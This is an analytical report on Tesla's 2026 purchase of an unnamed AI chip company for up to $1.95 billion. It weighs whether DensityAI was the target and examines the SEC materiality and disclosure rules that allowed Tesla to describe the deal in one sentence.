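OpenAI bought a whole company when it agreed in May 2025 to acquire io, a start-up co-founded by Jony Ive, Apple's former head of design, to develop AI devices. Bloomberg put the value at about $6.5 billion, all in OpenAI stock. OpenAI already owned 23% of io, so it was paying about $5 billion for the rest. About 55 engineers and other specialists joined OpenAI. Ive did not become an employee, but his separate design firm, LoveFrom, took on design work for OpenAI.

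| Deal | Reported price | Payment | Who moved | The company afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and Groq | About $20 billion | Cash, with stock for unvested shares | Founder, president and about 90% of staff | Independent |
| Nvidia and Enfabrica | Over $900 million | Cash and stock | Chief executive and other staff | Independent |
| OpenAI and io | About $6.5 billion, including the stake OpenAI already had | Stock | About 55 people, but not Ive | Part of OpenAI |
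| Tesla and its target | Up to $1.95 billion | Stock and awards | Not disclosed | Bought by Tesla |

Tesla's deal differs most in how much its recipients could lose. Axios reported that Groq's shareholders would receive about 85% of their money upfront and the rest in two instalments during 2026. Tesla made only about 11% of its price unconditional. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, since Tesla's total includes awards to staff and the Groq figure covers payments to shareholders. Even so, with a gap this wide, Tesla must either have had much greater doubts about the technology or have put much more of its price into pay.

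The reported terms of the other three deals included no deployment milestone. Groq was already selling computing time on its own chips, so Nvidia could test what it was licensing. OpenAI's position was more like Tesla's, because io had not released a product. OpenAI apparently dealt with the risk by paying in its own stock, and the press did not report that a large part of the payment depended on shipping a device.

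Tesla also bought the whole company, while Nvidia left two companies in existence. Licensing a start-up's technology and hiring its staff can be quicker than buying it, because merger review may be lighter or absent. The buyer also avoids the start-up's debts and lawsuits. But a non-exclusive licence lets competitors license the same technology. Buying the company would make sense if Tesla wanted to keep the technology to itself, so the purchase is some evidence that the product mattered. The evidence is only slight, because companies were buying start-ups for their staff long before it became common to license the technology and hire the staff instead.

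All of these deals are hard to classify as the purchase of a team or a product. Nvidia paid for both Groq's designs and the people who made them. OpenAI got about 55 people and whatever device they had started. Outsiders can at least name the people and look at the technology in those two deals, but they can't in Tesla's because the company it bought is unnamed.

### Whether the target was DensityAI

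Most speculation about the target has concerned DensityAI. Its founder, Ganesh Venkataramanan, led Dojo until late 2023. That December, Fortune (2023) reported that he had disappeared from Tesla's internal directories and that at least one other member of the group had left. Bill Chang, another Tesla veteran, is DensityAI's chief technology officer. According to Electrek, the company is building chips, hardware and software for AI data centres, aimed at customers in the car, robotics and industrial sectors.

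DensityAI is an obvious fit because it is an AI hardware company, its staff know Tesla's cars and data centres, and it works on roughly what Tesla gave up when it closed Dojo. Musk has since floated a "Dojo 3". If Tesla has changed its mind about Dojo, it might well want the Dojo team back.

But the speculation seems to have started from this fit, not from a source. Basenor reproduced a post of 28 April 2026 in which Fred Lambert, Electrek's editor-in-chief, speculated that Tesla had acquired DensityAI for up to $2 billion. Three months later, Electrek wrote that "market speculation" had centred on DensityAI, without mentioning that its editor had contributed to it. The two articles and the post therefore shouldn't be counted as separate evidence.

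Later news makes DensityAI an unlikely target. DIGITIMES's *Tesla senior chip engineer joins DensityAI as in-house plans face more strain* (2026) reported that Shishuang Sun, Tesla's senior director of AI hardware design, joined DensityAI in July 2026, just after the deal closed, to run packaging and system hardware. If Tesla had owned DensityAI by then, this would have been an internal transfer. But Electrek called DensityAI a competitor and Sun's move a loss for Tesla, and did not mention the hardware deal.

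Sun's move alone doesn't rule out an acquisition, because an employee who transfers to a newly bought subsidiary might well list it as his employer. DensityAI's fundraising is much stronger evidence against one, because investors don't normally negotiate to buy into a start-up that a car maker has already bought. In September, The Information's *Startup Founded by ex-Tesla Dojo Leaders Nears $10 Billion Valuation* reported that DensityAI was in advanced talks to raise hundreds of millions of dollars at a valuation of $10 billion, citing two people who knew of the discussions.

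DensityAI's managers also told potential investors that Amazon's cloud business had agreed to buy its chips if they met performance targets, according to *AI芯片初创企业DensityAI正进入融资谈判后期 投后估值接近100亿美元* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Eastmoney. The article relays other media reports, so it isn't independent confirmation of the fundraising. But a conditional sale to Amazon would be typical of an independent chip company looking for its first large customer.

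The price doesn't fit either. A $10 billion valuation is about five times the most Tesla agreed to pay, and 45 times the unconditional part. Start-up valuations can rise quickly, but DensityAI's investors would have had to accept $222 million, plus uncertain milestone payments, only a few months before other investors were ready to value the company at $10 billion.

DensityAI could still be involved less directly. For example, Tesla might have bought a smaller company that some former Dojo engineers founded separately, and outsiders might have confused the two, but there is no evidence for this.

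Neither Tesla nor DensityAI appears to have publicly confirmed or denied the link by early December 2026. Tesla did not immediately respond when Gizmodo asked about the deal in April. Silence from DensityAI would mean little, since a company trying to raise money has no particular duty to correct a rumour about another company's purchase.

In the most popular comment under Electrek's April article, a reader suggested instead that Tesla had rescued a failing company belonging to Musk or one of his cousins. The reader's only evidence was the precedent of SolarCity, which two of Musk's cousins ran and Tesla bought in 2016. Companies must disclose important deals with related parties in their accounts, and the quoted passages on the hardware deal mention no such relationship.

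### How the target's name would change the answer

If the target is DensityAI, the case for an acqui-hire would be much stronger. Tesla would be paying for people it once employed and whose work it decided to stop. If the 20 or so former Dojo employees held all of the conditional part, each would hold about $86 million. Kim's results would also be worrying, because these engineers had already left Tesla once to join a start-up.

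If the company packages and connects chips, that would suggest Tesla bought both a team and a product. Packaging means joining several chips into one unit, supplying it with power and removing its heat. Electrek described packaging as the industry's real bottleneck, and it was also Sun's speciality. Tesla could use a patented packaging method in AI6 or at Terafab, but it would need experienced people to make the method work in production.

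A start-up with a working processor and paying customers would suggest a product, especially if Tesla kept selling the processor to others.

The company's headcount may be more useful than its name for judging whether Tesla bought a team or a product. If all the conditional money went to employees, a team of 500 would receive about $3.5 million each, which over four years is generous but not extraordinary for senior chip engineers. A team of 30 would receive about $58 million each, which would be hard to explain as pay for ordinary engineering work. In that case, Tesla would have been paying for either a few exceptional people or a technology that only they could finish.

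The target's name could become public without an announcement from Tesla. Employees may update their online profiles, and buyers usually record patent transfers with the US Patent and Trademark Office, where anyone can search for them. But if Tesla bought the target's shares, there might be no transfer to record, because the patents could stay in the name of the target, now a Tesla subsidiary. Tesla will also attach a list of subsidiaries to its annual report, but the rules let it leave out small ones.

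## Why a deal of this size could be disclosed in one sentence

Tesla could disclose the deal in one sentence because $2 billion is a small sum for a company of its size. Several US rules require a buyer to give more detail once a deal passes a numerical threshold, but Tesla would have had to pay about $14 billion to reach the lowest threshold based on price. A company must also report a new agreement within four business days if it is "material", a term that has no numerical definition. Tesla seems to have decided that this agreement was not material, and it has not explained why.

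### What "material" means

In US securities law, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The Supreme Court set this test in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a case about shareholder votes, and extended it to share trading in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). For an event that may not happen, the Court considers both its probability and its size. If holders had a 30% chance of earning the entire conditional part of Tesla's price and would otherwise get none of it, the expected price would be about $741 million, not the full $1.95 billion.

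A company does not have to publish every material fact. The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* that silence is not misleading unless the company has a duty to disclose, so critics of Tesla's silence need to identify a specific rule that required it to disclose more.

Accountants often start with a 5% rule of thumb when they judge whether an error in a company's accounts is material. In 1999 the SEC's staff accepted that as a first step but warned companies not to rely on a percentage alone. For example, a small error can matter if it turns a loss into a profit.

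Percentages also depend on what the deal is compared with. The table uses figures from Tesla's first-quarter filing and a share price of about $376, from Electrek's *Tesla files to deliver Elon Musk’s $56 billion pay package* (2026).

| Tesla figure | Maximum price, $2.00 billion | Unconditional part, $222 million |
|---|---|---|
| Stock market value, $1.41 trillion | 0.14% | 0.02% |
| Total assets, $143.7 billion | 1.4% | 0.15% |
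| Shareholders' equity, $84.1 billion | 2.4% | 0.26% |
| First-quarter revenue, $22.4 billion | 8.9% | 1.0% |
| First-quarter net income, $477 million | 419% | 47% |

Total assets and market value are fairer comparisons for a purchase than net income, because Tesla did not charge the price against one quarter's profit. Electrek compared Tesla's AI deals with the company's $477 million of net income, which makes them look enormous.

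### The rule on new agreements

Item 1.01 of Form 8-K requires a company to disclose the date, parties and main terms of any material agreement outside its ordinary business. Buying a chip company is clearly outside Tesla's ordinary business, so Item 1.01 applied if the agreement was material to Tesla. None of the three 8-Ks that Equibles lists for the period looks like a notice of the deal.

SEC staff let a company disclose an agreement in its 10-Q instead of a Form 8-K if it signs the agreement in the last four business days before filing the 10-Q. The company must then give the same facts under "Other Information", near the end of the report. In its April filing, Tesla used that section to describe at length an agreement it had made with Elon Musk the day before it signed the report, and it attached the contract, but it did not mention the hardware deal there.

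Accounting rules require a note on an event after the reporting period only if leaving it out would make the accounts misleading. If Tesla thought it had to write Note 14, it is hard to see why the agreement was not material enough for an 8-K. This is the best legal argument against Tesla, though Electrek did not make it and wrote in July that "None of this is illegal". But companies can also disclose events as a precaution, and Tesla may have done so here.

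### The rules with numbers

Item 2.01 of Form 8-K covers completed purchases and, had it applied, would have required Tesla to identify the sellers, the assets and the price. It applies to a purchase of assets when the price or the assets' book value exceeds 10% of the buyer's total assets, and to a purchase of a business when the business is "significant" at the 20% level under tests in the SEC's rules on financial statements.

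Item 3.02 of Form 8-K covers sales of shares not registered with the SEC. A company the size of Tesla does not have to file under this item if the shares come to less than 1% of those outstanding. The hardware deal would add about 0.14%, or 0.27% in the earlier example where every award is an option.

A buyer must also file the audited accounts of a business it acquires if the business exceeds 20% on any of three tests, which compare:

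- the price with the buyer's stock market value
- the target's total assets with the buyer's
- the target's income and, where both companies have material revenue, its revenue with the buyer's

Nasdaq, where Tesla's shares trade, generally requires a shareholder vote when a company issues new shares equal to 20% or more of its existing shares for an acquisition.

| Rule | Threshold | Amount for Tesla | The hardware deal |
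|---|---|---|---|
| 8-K on a completed purchase of assets | 10% of total assets | $14.4 billion | $2.00 billion |
| 8-K on unregistered shares | 1% of shares | 37.6 million shares | About 5.3 million |
| Target's accounts: price | 20% of market value | About $282 billion | $2.00 billion |
| Target's accounts: assets | 20% of total assets | $27.6 billion | Not disclosed |
| Nasdaq shareholder vote | 20% of shares | 751 million shares | About 5.3 million |

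The SEC's test for market value uses an average from the month before the deal, so the $282 billion is approximate. The result would be the same at a much lower valuation. Investors other than Tesla's insiders held stock worth $892.93 billion in June 2025, according to Tesla's *Annual Report on Form 10-K for the Year Ended December 31, 2025* (2026). The deal's maximum price is 0.22% of that amount.

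The income test is harder to rule out, because a start-up's losses count as well as its profits. Tesla earned $748 million before tax in the first quarter. At that rate, a start-up with no revenue would have to lose about $600 million a year to reach the 20% threshold. That seems very unlikely for a company whose owners accepted $222 million without conditions.

Tesla's size probably explains why it did not have to file the target's accounts. Calling the deal an "asset acquisition" would not by itself have exempted Tesla, because the SEC has its own definition of a business. That definition depends mainly on whether the operations continue after the sale, and the SEC presumes that a separate company is a business.

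### Why the accounting rules did not require a name

Under ASC 855, the accounting standard on subsequent events, a company changes its figures if a later event reflects conditions that existed at the end of the quarter. If the conditions arose afterward, the company leaves the figures unchanged and, if the event is important enough, describes it and estimates its financial effect.

Tesla did both in Note 14. ASC 855 sets no minimum length and does not require the other party's name.

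The label "asset acquisition" mattered more in July. ASC 805 requires a company that makes a material purchase of a business to disclose the target's name, the date and the main reasons for the deal. The rules on buying assets have no equivalent list of required disclosures. If Tesla had bought a business, it might still have avoided naming it by treating the purchase as immaterial, but it would have needed to defend that judgement.

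The SpaceX investment fell under related-party rules because of Musk's position at both companies, and Tesla described it in a separate note. Those rules explain the detail in the 10-Q, but not the long discussion in the shareholder letter.

### The case against Tesla's silence

Electrek's main complaint is that "investors have a right to know what they're paying for". Shareholders who knew the target's name could look up its founders, patents and earlier fundraising. If they knew the milestones, they could estimate how likely Tesla was to pay the conditional part of the price. The expected price is $395 million if Tesla has a 10% chance of paying all of that part, and about $1.78 billion if the chance is 90%. Tesla has given shareholders little to help them choose between those figures beyond the word "improbable".

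Secrecy also makes it harder to hold managers to account later. If Tesla wrote off the patent in 2028, shareholders could not tell whether the chip had failed, the engineers had left or Tesla had overpaid. They also could not compare the result with what managers had promised.

Shareholders must therefore rely on the directors to check the deal. *Tesla (TSLA) proxy shows a board getting ready for a SpaceX merger* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Ira Ehrenpreis, who chairs Tesla's pay and governance committees, joined SpaceX's board in February. There is no evidence that this affected the hardware purchase. But Tesla and SpaceX are working together on Terafab, so shareholders might reasonably want to know which company would benefit from the technology.

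Electrek also contrasted Tesla's silence with its habit of posting on X about every small expansion of its robotaxi service. Electrek brought the deal to wider attention in April, and Gizmodo credited it with the first report.

Electrek's comparison with Tesla's earlier acquisitions is weaker. In April it called them "far smaller", citing $96 million of them in 2019, but it left out SolarCity, which Tesla agreed to buy in 2016 for about $2.6 billion in stock. That was roughly a third of Tesla's assets, which were about $8 billion at the end of 2015. A purchase of the same relative size would now cost more than $45 billion. Tesla announced the SolarCity deal, filed SolarCity's accounts and held a shareholder vote, partly because Musk had a large stake in both companies.

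Tesla did not need shareholder approval for a deal of this size and did not ask for it, although Electrek wrote that the company was "essentially asking shareholders to approve" the dilution. The lack of a vote arguably makes Electrek's complaint stronger.

### Possible replies

Tesla has not publicly answered these criticisms. It could argue that a deal worth 1.4% of its assets and 0.14% of its market value is too small to matter to someone deciding whether to buy the shares. If Tesla described every contract of that relative size, investors would have thousands of pages to read.

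But the price may be a poor guide to the deal's importance. Suppose investors thought the chip had a 10% chance of succeeding, and that success would add 5%, or about $70 billion, to Tesla's market value. The deal would then be worth about $7 billion to them, more than three times its maximum price. Much of Tesla's valuation depends on AI products that earn little so far, so an investor could reasonably care more about a chip purchase than about a warehouse that cost the same.

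Electrek suggested commercial secrecy as a legitimate reason for the brief disclosure. A milestone such as "100,000 cars by the end of 2028" would reveal to competitors when Tesla planned to use the chip. Knowing the target's name would help them recruit its engineers or guess what Tesla's own chips lacked. Secrecy is a good reason to disclose no more than the rules require, but the Supreme Court held in *Basic* that a company's wish for secrecy does not make a material fact immaterial.

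Tesla also has less reason to keep the company's name secret than the milestones, because the company's former investors, suppliers and job applicants presumably know who bought it, and competitors can ask them. Electrek also suggested that the deal might not have been final, but that explanation stopped applying when Tesla closed it.

Tesla could also argue that shareholders bear most of the cost only if the conditions are met. This is a fair argument for the milestone awards, since Tesla would be using the technology by then, but it is weaker for any awards that require only continued service.

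Together, these replies make a stronger case for withholding the milestones than for withholding the name. Tesla could name the company and describe its technology in a paragraph without publishing a product timetable.

### Where else shareholders could look

Each 10-Q has an item on unregistered share sales, including those below 1%. The company must give the date of each sale, the number of shares, the buyers or type of buyer, and the legal exemption it used. An entry for this deal could therefore supply the closing date and the number of shares, two of the facts missing from Tesla's description.

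Tesla wrote "None" under this item in April, but that answer covered the quarter before Tesla signed the agreement. The second-quarter entry matters most because Tesla closed the deal in that quarter. Electrek's report on the second-quarter filing did not mention the item. In the third-quarter report, the item is on page 41, where the next three items also begin, so any entry must be short. It would cover only shares sold between July and September.

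Tesla would have nothing to report under the item if it had registered the shares. Tesla's *Registration Statement on Form S-8* (2026), from April, covers only the shares for Musk's 2018 award, so it does not register shares for this deal. Awards to the target's staff might not need a new registration if Tesla granted them under an existing employee share plan.

The target's former owners may have little reason to ask Tesla to register their shares, and the registration document would normally name them. Registration would let them sell freely, but holders of unregistered shares in a company like Tesla can usually sell after six months. For shares issued at closing, that period ends between 1 October and 30 December 2026.

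The purchase agreement would contain far more detail. Tesla did not attach it to the first-quarter 10-Q, where the only contract among the exhibits is Musk's. A material contract signed in April would have been due with the second-quarter report. Even then, SEC rules let companies black out immaterial terms that they treat as confidential.

Shareholders did not get a vote on the deal at the annual meeting on 3 December. Lambert reported that the proxy statement listed three items for a vote: the re-election of three directors, an advisory vote on executive pay and the choice of auditor. At the 2025 meeting, shareholders did vote on a proposal asking the board to invest in xAI, which later became part of SpaceX.

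A proxy statement must also describe transactions above $120,000 in which a director, an executive or one of their close relatives has a material interest. That threshold does not rise with the company's size. If Musk or one of his relatives had owned a substantial part of the target, as the reader who commented on Electrek's April article suspected, Tesla could not have left the deal out of its proxy statement because $2 billion was small for the company.
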